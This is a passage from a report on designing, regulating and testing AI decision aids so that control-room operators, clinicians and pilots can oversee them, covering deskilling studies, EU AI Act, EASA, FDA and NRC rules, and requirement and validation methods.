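| Transparency | Makes its advice understandable | "This grid plan works only if the wind drops after 16:00" |
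| Exploration | Lets the operator investigate a question or try out an idea | A train dispatcher simulates holding a freight train for four minutes and sees which other trains it delays |
| Prompting (the framework's term is "animation") | Asks the operator to reflect or contribute | "This plan uses a new switching scheme. Does it fit what you know about substation 5?" |
| Mirroring | Shows operators patterns in their own decisions | "In 18 of your last 20 conflicts like this one, you turned the slower aircraft" |

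Together, these could help people learn from ordinary work. Suppose a dispatcher notices that holding a certain regional train often delays a whole line. The assistant asks why, and the dispatcher suspects a stretch of single track. The assistant then shows data from past delays that supports or contradicts this, and the dispatcher tries a different holding point in a simulation. By the end, the dispatcher understands the railway better and can use that knowledge when the assistant is down.

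Leyli-abadi and colleagues apply the framework to GridOptions, the planning tool in TenneT's control room. They find that it supports decisions but does not directly address learning, trust or motivation. They suggest that it could alert operators when it recommends a kind of remedy they haven't seen before and ask them whether its advice fits what they know.

Neither paper tests whether operators learn more with these proposals. Prompting could also get in the way during an emergency, and operators may tire of repeated questions as they do of useless alerts.

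### When mirroring becomes surveillance

Mirroring could show operators patterns in their own decisions that they can't easily see. A grid operator might discover that they reject 12% of the assistant's plans by day and 30% at night, and wonder whether tiredness makes them too suspicious or the night-time forecasts are worse.

If a manager sees the same figures, the operator may accept more plans at night just to bring the number down, and the data would no longer show how they really decide.

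Employers therefore need to keep event logs separate from habit profiles. An event log shows what the system and the operator did during one incident, and investigators need it to assign blame fairly. A habit profile tracks one operator's choices over months. It mainly helps that operator learn, so the operator should control who sees it and be able to delete it. Managers who want to improve the system can use totals for the whole control room, provided the group is large enough that individuals can't be identified.

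Monitoring can extend beyond operators' decisions to their mental state. Mussi and colleagues propose estimating operators' stress and mental performance in real time from physiological measurements, so that an assistant can adapt the information and tasks it gives them. They want assistants to seem friendlier "without the human explicit perception". The adaptation is meant to help operators, who may be too overloaded to adjust a display themselves. But operators wouldn't know why information had disappeared, and their employer would hold intimate data about who copes badly with pressure.

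A more respectful version would ask operators for consent beforehand and process the measurements without storing them. It would also show a short notice such as "display simplified: high workload", with a button to restore the full view. Consent means little if operators lose promotions for refusing, so those who decline should be able to do the job with an ordinary display.

A designer can't avoid influencing operators, because some plan has to come first on the list. A reasonable test is whether operators would accept the influence if they knew about it. They would probably accept a list labelled "sorted by highest line load". They would object if they discovered that the software had been putting the plans that save the company money first, and that objection is a good sign that the design manipulates them.

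### Do operators lose their skills?

An operator who has lost the skill to do the work unaided can neither take over nor judge the advice properly. The best-known evidence that AI causes this loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the bowel with a camera. An AI tool marks suspected polyps on the live image. The usual measure of a physician's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

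*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 physicians at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI, the date of an examination determined whether the physician used it. The study compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of examinations that detected an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The study found no change in the detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, but these were rare.

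Other changes at the centres could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the physicians may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the physicians may have changed their habits instead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists seasonal variation as another possible cause.

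In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to the word "deskilling". They think physicians may shift their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall, and that this shift is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Replying to these and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues called their own work "hypothesis-generating".

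A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Physicians | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
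|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced group's improvement with AI was statistically significant, but the trial doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced physicians, the results are consistent with a fall to roughly 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced physicians did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and that group's growing experience could have hidden some loss.

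Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing could reconcile the two studies. The Norwegian physicians had stopped using AI by the time researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Polish physicians were still switching between days with and without it. Physicians who are used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively on days without AI, and recover once it is gone for good. That would be a change of habit, as Osmani suggested, and easier to reverse than a lost skill.

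If so, practice with the AI off may not be enough. Almost half of the Polish examinations after AI was introduced were done without it, and detection fell in those examinations. Neither study tested this, but practice might work better if physicians also learned what they had missed, for example in a simulator, or with software that hides its marks until they have finished a section of the bowel.

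### When should other people's safety come first?

Patients and passengers don't take risks so that professionals can enjoy exercising their judgement. If a system is more accurate than the people who override it, respect for patients is a strong reason to limit both overrides and practice without the system. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, if physicians performed 100 colonoscopies without AI to maintain their skills, they would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients.

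The real loss to patients may be smaller. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that physicians in such trials performed worse than usual without AI because they had got used to it, which would exaggerate the benefit. If the whole 6-point drop in Poland were due to AI and also occurred in those trials, only about 2 points of the benefit would remain. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing measurable from AI, so they could practise without it with little harm to patients. The decision is harder for trainees, who gained the most from AI but also have the most to learn from practising without it.

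Aviation shows that limiting an operator's discretion can be right. In normal operation, an Airbus flight computer overrides any command that would stall the aircraft, and Elish acknowledges that highly automated systems have made flying significantly safer. But flight 447 lost this protection when its sensors failed, and two of its three pilots had flown mostly in aircraft that provided it. Airlines that rely on such protection also have to train pilots to fly without it.

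It may also make sense to leave some decisions with people even when the system is better at them. In Espinal Maya's economic model, employees put less effort into their own judgement once the AI decides, so an employer who needs that judgement may do better not to delegate the decision to the AI. This could apply to a hospital that needs physicians who can notice when the AI is wrong.

Safety can justify taking a decision away from an operator, but it doesn't justify blaming them for it or hiding how the interface influences them. An airline can forbid pilots to override a limit and still tell them why it exists, show when it is active, and accept responsibility if the limit causes an accident.

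## What do laws and regulators require of the interface?

Employers have reasons of safety, autonomy and dignity to give operators time, information and a working override, but the law requires only some of this. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering what operators need, though its articles on human oversight don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and sets its strictest duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A software firm might provide a grid assistant that a grid company deploys. A grid company that builds its own assistant is both. The Act calls all such companies "operators" and refers to the dispatcher or nurse at the screen as one of the "natural persons to whom human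 oversight is assigned".

### What the provider owes

*Article 13* of the amended EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, any circumstances that could reduce it, and the measures for human oversight. Where relevant, they must also specify the input data and describe any means the system has of explaining its output.

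Providers owe this information to the organisation, so a hospital could receive complete instructions that its physicians never see during a shift. A specification of the input data also does not show physicians the data itself. For example, the provider of a sepsis tool could list lactate as a required input without indicating on the screen that today's value is an assumption. The article also does not plainly require a reason for each recommendation, since the clause on explanations concerns what the instructions must contain.

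*Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Its fourth paragraph lists five things the system must enable those people to do. The table gives examples of what each could mean for a grid assistant.

| Clause | What the person must be able to do | Possible example |
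|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | The screen marks a load reading that hasn't changed for an hour |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes cases in which the assistant was wrong and operators followed it |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The alert reads "load 112% of limit" instead of "overloaded by 112%" |
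| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The operator can refuse a switch at substation 5, or undo one the system has made |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stopping halfway through a switching sequence leaves no line overloaded |

The clause on automation bias is the weakest of the five because it requires only awareness. A provider could argue that a page in the training manual satisfies it. The students in the 200-mission experiment knew that their aid was imperfect and still accepted more than a quarter of its wrong recommendations.

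To meet the last clause, the provider has to work out what a safe state is at every step, because a stop button that halts the assistant between two switching steps may leave the grid in a worse state than before.

None of the five clauses mentions time. The operator who had one minute left to decide about the overloaded line had a "reject" button, so the design meets the clause on overriding if that clause is read literally. A stronger objection to the design is that the first paragraph of Article 14 requires effective oversight, and nobody could provide that in one minute. It is uncertain whether a regulator or court would accept that argument.

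Providers also have some room in how they comply. The five clauses apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build a measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out. The article sets a specific procedure only for remote biometric identification, not for systems used in power grids or hospitals. Two competent people must normally confirm a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it.

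### What the employer owes

*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These conditions cover much of what makes an override usable. A grid operator who must reach a supervisor by phone before reducing a generator's output arguably lacks the authority. The article doesn't define support, which might include enough staff to leave time for checking.

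Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. If they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. This requirement concerns the general suitability of the data, so a grid company could comply with it and still have a sensor get stuck one afternoon.

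Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control. The logs could protect an operator from unfair blame, but Article 26 doesn't give the operator a right to see them or add an account of what happened. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives, but the article doesn't require their consent.

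None of these three articles places a duty on the operator personally. An operator who misses a wrong recommendation hasn't broken them, although an employer or a professional body may still find fault under other rules.

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the EU AI Act already applies, and it covers every AI system, whatever its risk. AI literacy means the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough of it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty in July 2026. Providers and deployers now have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

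### When the duties start

The same regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are regulated products or safety components in them, such as many medical devices.

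Lawmakers attributed the delay to national authorities being set up late and technical standards not being ready. Under EU product law, a company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, each provider has to decide for itself what "effectively overseen" means for a control-room display, and may find out years later that an authority disagrees.

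The Commission had proposed that the duties start only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). So the duties will start then even if the standards are late again. The Commission must ask the standards bodies for joint standards that cover both the AI Act and product law, and by August 2027 it must publish guidelines on complying with both.

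A provider that has lawfully sold or put into service even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep supplying the same model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A hospital supplier with a poor override screen may therefore have a reason to leave it alone, because a thorough redesign could make all the duties apply at once.

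### Which systems count as high-risk?

The oversight articles apply only to high-risk AI systems. Annex III covers AI systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. The European Union changed the definition of a safety component in 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of areas such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

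The provider determines the intended purpose, so a company could describe its grid assistant as a tool for efficiency. The second test limits this. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that times a lift's doors. Even if the provider intends it only to make the lift efficient, it is a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone.

Grid tools are harder to classify. In the examples in *Critical Infrastructure*, the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system is high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns. A system that warns the control centre of a coming outage so that the operator can switch loads is not high-risk, and neither is an assistant that predicts energy consumption and gives recommendations. A real-time translation tool, however, is high-risk if transport staff need it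 to talk to drivers.

The Commission reasons that the outage-warning system is one precaution among several, doesn't act by itself, and only adds to the operator's options. It also argues that a false warning doesn't cause an outage. This reasoning leaves out missed warnings, which can lead operators who have learned to rely on the system to fail to respond to a problem.

The assistant that recommended a remedy for line 7 might or might not be classified as high-risk. It supports a decision about load distribution, as the high-risk system does, but leaves the switching to a person, as the warning system does. The guidelines are still a draft, and the two examples are so similar that the Commission may need to explain the difference.

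The rules for medical devices are more straightforward. An AI system that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. The oversight articles then apply directly, although the Commission can relax specific requirements where medical device law already gives equal or better protection.

### Aviation

Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft, air traffic systems, trains or marine equipment, which have their own safety laws. Lawmakers added machinery to this group in July 2026. For aviation, the Act instead changes the EU's aviation law so that the Commission must take the high-risk design requirements "into account" when it writes rules on AI safety components. The Omnibus extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation law. The duty is looser than an order to copy the requirements. It covers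 Articles 13 and 14 but not the deployer's duties in Article 26, so competence and staffing are still left to aviation's own rules.

The details come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA. Its most developed guidance is Issue 2 of its AI Concept Paper, which EASA (2024) published in March 2024. The paper covers two levels of machine learning, and EASA's wider plan has four:

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
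|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting old flight data |
| 1 | Assists a person with information or a decision | Recommending that a controller turn aircraft A |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Sending the turn while the controller supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Separating aircraft alone |

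The examples in the table are illustrations, and a real system's level would depend on its details. The levels roughly distinguish systems that advise a person from systems that act under supervision. EASA's guidance for Level 2 adds material on how people and AI systems share authority.

The Concept Paper covers explanations for development and for analysis after operations in one chapter, and operational explainability, meaning what the pilot or controller gets while working, in the chapter on human factors. This split is sensible because developers and controllers need different things. The Alicante runway assistant, which has a target reading time for each layer of explanation, follows this guidance.

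The human factors chapter also has objectives for human-AI teaming, the style of the interface, and the management of errors and system failures. Applicants carry out an ethics-based assessment as well, using an EU list of questions about trustworthy AI adapted to aviation. Its headings include human agency and oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. Under the privacy heading, an assessor can ask who can see a pilot's stress measurements, which a purely technical safety assessment might omit.

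EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable but not "definitive or detailed guidance". They can still matter in practice, because a company seeking approval for an AI system needs some basis for discussing it with the regulator, and EASA can bring the material into an individual certification project.

EASA has started to turn this guidance into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The notice's requirements cover transparency and human oversight, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes them as independent of any particular technology. The notice sets out a general framework, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to particular fields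 of aviation.

In September 2026 EASA still presented the notice as a proposal. In June it had published a draft Issue 3 of the Concept Paper and opened it to comments for ten weeks. The draft adds Level 3 and further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This is a better question than whether an override exists. Regulators who asked it might have found Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to an unwanted stabiliser movement unrealistic.

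### The FDA's test for medical advice

US law gives makers of some medical software a reason to show the basis of its advice. In 2016, Congress excluded certain decision support software from the definition of a medical device, so its makers don't have to comply with device regulations. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January.

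The software has to meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The fourth criterion, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation.

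According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review adds that the software should present relevant information about the particular patient, including what is unknown.

The system that recommended a litre of fluid for a 70-year-old with a suspected infection might pass this part of the test by showing the blood pressure and blood results it used, with a note that nobody has examined the heart with ultrasound. This goes further than Article 13, under which it is enough for the instructions to specify the inputs.

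The same software could still fail if the patient were deteriorating fast. The FDA considers the urgency of the decision and the software's level of automation when it judges whether a professional can really review the basis for its recommendation, as the National Law Review explains. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't made clear when a decision is "time-critical". Even so, the agency has recognised that information is of little use to someone with no time to read it, a point missing from the five clauses of Article 14.

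A product that fails the test isn't banned, but its maker has to meet the rules for medical devices unless another exemption applies. Software that passes falls outside those rules, so in the US a clear explanation can replace regulatory review. In the EU, by contrast, if medical software needs an outside assessment as a device, its provider has the oversight duties however well a physician can follow the reasoning.

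The FDA's test also concerns whether a clinician could review the basis of the advice. Clinicians may not review it even when they can, as happened with the intensive care physicians in the simulated ward.

### Nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first version of its guidelines for control-room interfaces, NUREG-0700, in 1981, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The current version, the third revision, dates from 2020. The guidelines cover displays, alarms, controls and automation in much more detail than the AI Act does, and the Commission's staff use them to review a plant's design.

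NUREG-0700 is guidance, so a plant's designers can propose another way to satisfy the regulations behind it, but in practice they have to justify departing from its guidelines. A reviewer can check many of the guidelines by looking at the screen, for example to see whether an alarm is legible and whether related values appear together. Such a check could have exposed the missing water-level instrument at Three Mile Island, but it can't establish that an operator will notice when an AI system's advice is wrong.

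### Can people do what the law asks of them?

Critics of the AI Act argue that people may be unable to perform the oversight it assigns them, and the experiments on wrong advice give this argument some support. The Act requires high-risk systems to be both accurate and overseen by people, but people seem to check accurate systems less, so meeting the accuracy requirement may make the oversight requirement harder to meet.

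The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and working conditions, which also cause automation bias. Providers have to enable people to remain aware of the bias, but a software company can't stop a hospital from doubling a physician's patient load. The paper also finds the awareness duty difficult to enforce. An inspector can check whether a nurse attended a course on automation bias, but not whether the nurse remains aware of it while working.

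Naming an overseer may also make everyone else less vigilant. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, one specialist complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is looking at it. The overseer may then become a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

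Defenders of the Act can fairly reply that the operator was never meant to be the only safeguard. Article 14 presents oversight as protection against risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management. The article also requires oversight to be effective, so a provider can't comply just by including a "reject" button if operators can't realistically catch the system's errors. And imperfect oversight can still prevent harm, since the intensive care physicians stopped most of the unsafe recommendations.

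The second reply depends on how authorities and courts interpret "effectively", and standards could settle much of that. If a standard only lists features, such as a stop button and a training course, the critics will be largely right. To avoid this, a standard would have to require evidence that operators catch errors when they use the interface in question.

The criticism is strongest where regulators ask less of a system because they expect a person to check it. The Commission leaves outage warnings out of the high-risk category partly because an operator decides what to do about them. The FDA's exclusion depends on a professional being able to review the advice. EASA would let some tools avoid formal qualification, but only if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. EASA's condition is the safest of the three because it requires the check to happen. The other two require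 only that a check be possible, and the experiments give little reason to assume that a busy operator will do it.

The table compares the main needs with these rules as of December 2026. "High-risk dates" means 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components.

| Operator's need | Rule | Who must act | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the system's limits | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14(4)(a) | Provider | Law, from the high-risk dates |
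| Interpret a recommendation | AI Act, Articles 13(1) and 14(4)(c) | Provider | Law, from the high-risk dates |
| Get explanations in time, in aviation | EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Applicant for approval | Guidance; proposed rules in NPA 2025-07 |
| See the input data | AI Act, Article 13: specifications only, where appropriate | Provider | Law, from the high-risk dates |
| See the patient's data and what is unknown | FDA guidance, fourth criterion | Software maker seeking the exclusion | Guidance on a law already in force |
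| Resist automation bias | AI Act, Article 14(4)(b): awareness only | Provider | Law, from the high-risk dates |
| Override, reverse and stop | AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | Provider | Law, from the high-risk dates |
| Have enough time to check | No explicit clause in Article 14; FDA weighs urgency | Software maker seeking the exclusion | Guidance on a law already in force |
| Have competence, authority and support | AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployer | Law, from the high-risk dates |
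| Understand AI in general | AI Act, Article 4 | Provider and deployer | Law, already in force |
| Have a record of events | AI Act, Article 26(6): logs kept at least six months | Deployer | Law, from the high-risk dates |
| Have readable displays, alarms and controls in a US nuclear plant | NUREG-0700 | Plant designer or owner | Guidance for the regulator's reviews |

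## How does a need become a requirement that can be tested?

Before a regulator or employer can ask for evidence that operators catch errors, someone has to turn what operators need into requirements a system can fail. Engineers write these requirements with "shall", as in "the assistant shall show the predicted load on line 12".

### Why "the system shall be explainable" fails

The requirement "the system shall be explainable" doesn't specify who needs the explanation, when, or of what. Two testers could therefore disagree about whether a grid assistant meets it, and neither could prove the other wrong. One might point to a clear forty-page manual, and the other to an operator who had one minute and understood nothing.

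*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) offers a template for explainability requirements, in which a system must be explainable for a target group, in a context, with respect to a particular thing. For an assistant that advises grid operators, that could mean explaining to an operator, during an overload with less than ten minutes left, why it chose a particular remedy. The tester still needs a way to tell whether the explanation succeeded. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) reports that participants at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck were unsure how to make such requirements measurable.

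In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) drew on published guidance, interviews and a survey of 20 practitioners to identify ten properties of a well-written explainability requirement. These include verifiability (an objective test exists) and singularity (the requirement covers only one thing). The team also built a drafting tool that uses a language model. Developers found one of its drafts especially hard to implement. The draft required explanations "to make the user interface of the mathematics app easier to understand", but didn't specify which parts were confusing, when to explain them or how to check the result.

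Practitioners also ranked correctness highly, but Obaidi and colleagues left it off the list because no one can tell from a requirement's wording whether anyone needs what it describes. Asking users isn't enough either, because people tend to say yes when offered an explanation, so a designer has to start from the work users do.

### From task to threshold

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects plant designers to do this. Under the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), they start from the plant's goals, work out which functions achieve them, and divide those functions between people and machines. They then break the human part into tasks and identify the alarms, displays and controls each task requires. Here is the same sequence for the overloaded line, with invented thresholds:

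| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Task | Replace an unsuitable remedy before protective equipment disconnects line 7 |
| Need | Know how long each alternative remains possible |
| Requirement | The assistant shall show, beside each remedy, the latest time at which the operator can start it |
| Measures | Error in the time shown; share of trials in which the operator starts a working remedy in time |
| Thresholds | At most 15 seconds; at least 95% |

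An engineer can check the 15 seconds without an operator by comparing the screen with the simulator's own calculation. This is verification, which tests whether the system meets its specification. Checking the 95% requires operators because it is part of validation, which tests whether the system does its job in use. An assistant can pass verification and fail validation if the time it shows is correct but nobody notices it.

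The NRC lists four possible bases for a threshold: an engineering analysis, one existing system used as a benchmark, the record of many earlier systems, or expert judgement. The deadline for line 7 comes from engineering analysis. The 95% might come from how often operators succeed with their present tools. Designers should set the threshold before the test, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose one that the system has already met.

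### What existing requirements leave out

Designers can borrow requirements as well as write their own. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into six categories and 21 subcategories. Of another 448 requirements used to test the scheme, 412 fitted an existing subcategory.

A NASA standard requires decision aids to notify the operator "when a problem or situation is beyond the aid's capability". Only three of the 361 requirements in the first collection were of this kind, and none of the 448 in the second. The second collection had only four requirements on overriding or shutting down the system and one on recovering from failure. Mavridou and colleagues conclude that specifications neglect failure, restart and handover.

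The gap may be partly due to the search, which left out the term "human-machine teaming" to keep the focus on robots and so may have missed rules for software that only gives advice. The number of requirements is also a poor measure of their force, since a single binding rule can matter more than twenty recommendations. The subcategories are still a useful checklist, because a designer can sort the requirements in a draft specification into them and see which are empty.

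The NASA requirement is hard to test as written, because an aid may not recognise its own limits. A designer can replace it with several requirements, each for a condition that software can detect:

- A required input is missing.
- More equipment has failed than the calculation allows for.
- No remedy keeps every line within its limit.
- Live power flows differ from the forecast by more than a set amount.

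A tester can create each condition and check whether the notice appears. The last condition would have applied to the overload at TenneT that the forecast missed. Operators will still have to recognise situations that aren't on the list, and only a test with operators can show how well they do this.

Other published requirements also need more work. Mavridou and colleagues quote one for "enough information" about an unfolding event to let the operator "intervene effectively", but it doesn't define "enough" or "effectively". Situation awareness has no category of its own in the taxonomy because many kinds of requirement contribute to it. A designer can require a display, but then has to measure whether it makes operators aware of the situation.

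### Reviewing a design without users

Some faults are visible before any operator tries the system. A reviewer can compare the design with heuristics, which are broad rules of good design. The advice on displays from Jalaeian and colleagues takes the form of 14 heuristics, grouped by what people and machines have to do together:

| Joint work | Heuristics, in brief |
|---|---|
| Detecting events | Signals stand out and differ from one another; data form patterns that reveal events |
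| Making sense of them | The display reflects the real situation's complexity and uncertainty; data appear with their context |
| Adapting | The technology is no more assertive than necessary; people can take full control; people can do more or less of the work themselves |
| Shifting perspective | Overview and details appear together; moving between views is easy |
| Coordinating | People can see how the system works in general, why it gave this output, what mode it is in, what it will do next, and where it no longer matches the world |

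Jalaeian and colleagues turned their literature review into a set of requirements for machines, written as heuristics. Eight practitioners used the heuristics to evaluate five designs, and the researchers then revised the heuristics. Thirteen other practitioners, with one to 25 years' experience, each evaluated two technologies. They scored every heuristic from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied), gave a written reason for each score and commented on the wording. The researchers used this feedback to revise the heuristics again.

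A reviewer could apply the heuristics to Mussi and colleagues' prototype grid screen in an afternoon. The alert "overloaded by 112%" would probably score poorly on context because it doesn't show whether the load is rising or falling. The recommendations panel would score poorly on explaining the output. On assertiveness, Jalaeian and colleagues place recommendations midway between neutrally displaying data and taking control, so the reviewer should consider how much harm a misleading recommendation could do.

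The NRC requires a more systematic check, in which the designer compares an inventory of displays and controls with the task analysis. A display counts as a discrepancy if it is missing, has the wrong range or precision, or serves no task. A load gauge that stops at 110% would fail this check if operators must handle loads of 120%.

A review of this kind can't establish whether people will use what the screen offers. A reviewer might have scored the heatmaps in the chest X-ray trial highly, but the heatmaps didn't help clinicians resist the biased model.

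### Measuring awareness, reliance and time

To measure situation awareness, a tester can freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions. For the grid, these might be "What is the load on line 7?" to test perception, "Could the grid survive the loss of line 12?" to test understanding, and "Which line will carry the most power in ten minutes?" to test projection. The tester scores the answers against the simulator's data, so operators get no credit for confident but wrong answers.

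Freezing a simulation to question operators interrupts their work, and those who expect it may start memorising numbers. According to a paper from the Spanish engineering company Tecnatom, in OECD NEA's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), freezing is suitable for research, but licensing tests should run realistically and without interruption. Observers can then record who did what and when, and which displays they used. For example, an operator who reduces a generator's output just before the evening peak has probably foreseen the peak.

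A test of reliance needs a planned mix of right and wrong advice, and it should report the hit rate and the correct rejection rate separately. The wrong advice should include different kinds of error, such as a false sensor reading, an overlooked constraint and a remedy that would work too late. Some trials should contain a problem the assistant misses, to test for errors of omission. A tester can prepare each case in two versions, one with right advice and one with wrong, and give them to different operators. Otherwise, a low correct rejection rate might only mean that the cases with wrong advice were harder.

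Timing each stage of an override separately helps show where the delay is. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* is a study plan that moves from a hazard analysis to safety requirements for the model and its interface, then to simulated tests of time-to-recognition and time-to-action. In a grid test, testers could start the clock when wrong advice appears, then record when the operator first questions it and when they start a working alternative. If recognition takes four minutes and starting the alternative takes one more, a larger "reject" button won't help much. Testers should report the slowest trials as well as the average, since a single late override can be enough to lose a line.

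Workload also needs measuring, because automation doesn't reliably reduce it. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report two nuclear simulator studies in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*. They compared automation that waits for consent with automation that proceeds unless the operator objects. In some scenarios, the second kind increased time pressure and workload, particularly in simpler tasks. Physiological measurements also showed effects that participants' own ratings did not.

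### Testing the whole control room

An assistant that passes each of these tests may still cause problems when operators also have to watch forty other displays and answer the telephone. The nuclear industry therefore finishes its testing with integrated system validation, in which complete crews work through realistic scenarios in a simulator that closely reproduces the control room, including its lighting and noise.

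The NRC's criteria make it harder for a designer to arrange a favourable result. The people who run the test must never have worked on the design. The crews must represent the plant's operators, so the designer can't choose the best ones or use people who took part in earlier evaluations. The tests cover both minimum and normal staffing. Scenarios must include failed sensors, failed displays, sudden changes in workload, and problems the written procedures don't fully cover, and the designer must not favour scenarios that will probably end well.

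The NRC also separates pass/fail measures from diagnostic ones. For a grid control room, a pass/fail measure might be whether the crew kept every line within its limits. Situation awareness and workload could be diagnostic measures that help explain why a crew failed.

Validation comes so late that serious faults are expensive to fix. The Tecnatom paper points out that people building a nuclear plant can't wait until the end to find out whether its design works, and recommends testing parts of the design earlier.

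### Joint activity testing

Integrated validation tests the crew and its equipment together, but an AI assistant might happen to give good advice in every scenario. Joint activity testing deliberately varies how well the AI performs. Morey and Rayo, who ran the experiment with nurses and misleading predictions, developed the method at Ohio State University. A test of the grid assistant could go like this:

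1. Choose cases that range from easy to very hard, and define what makes them hard, such as the number of simultaneous faults.
2. Run the assistant alone on every case, and sort the cases by whether its performance is strong, mediocre or poor.
3. Have operators work on the cases with and without the assistant, making sure that nobody sees the same case twice.
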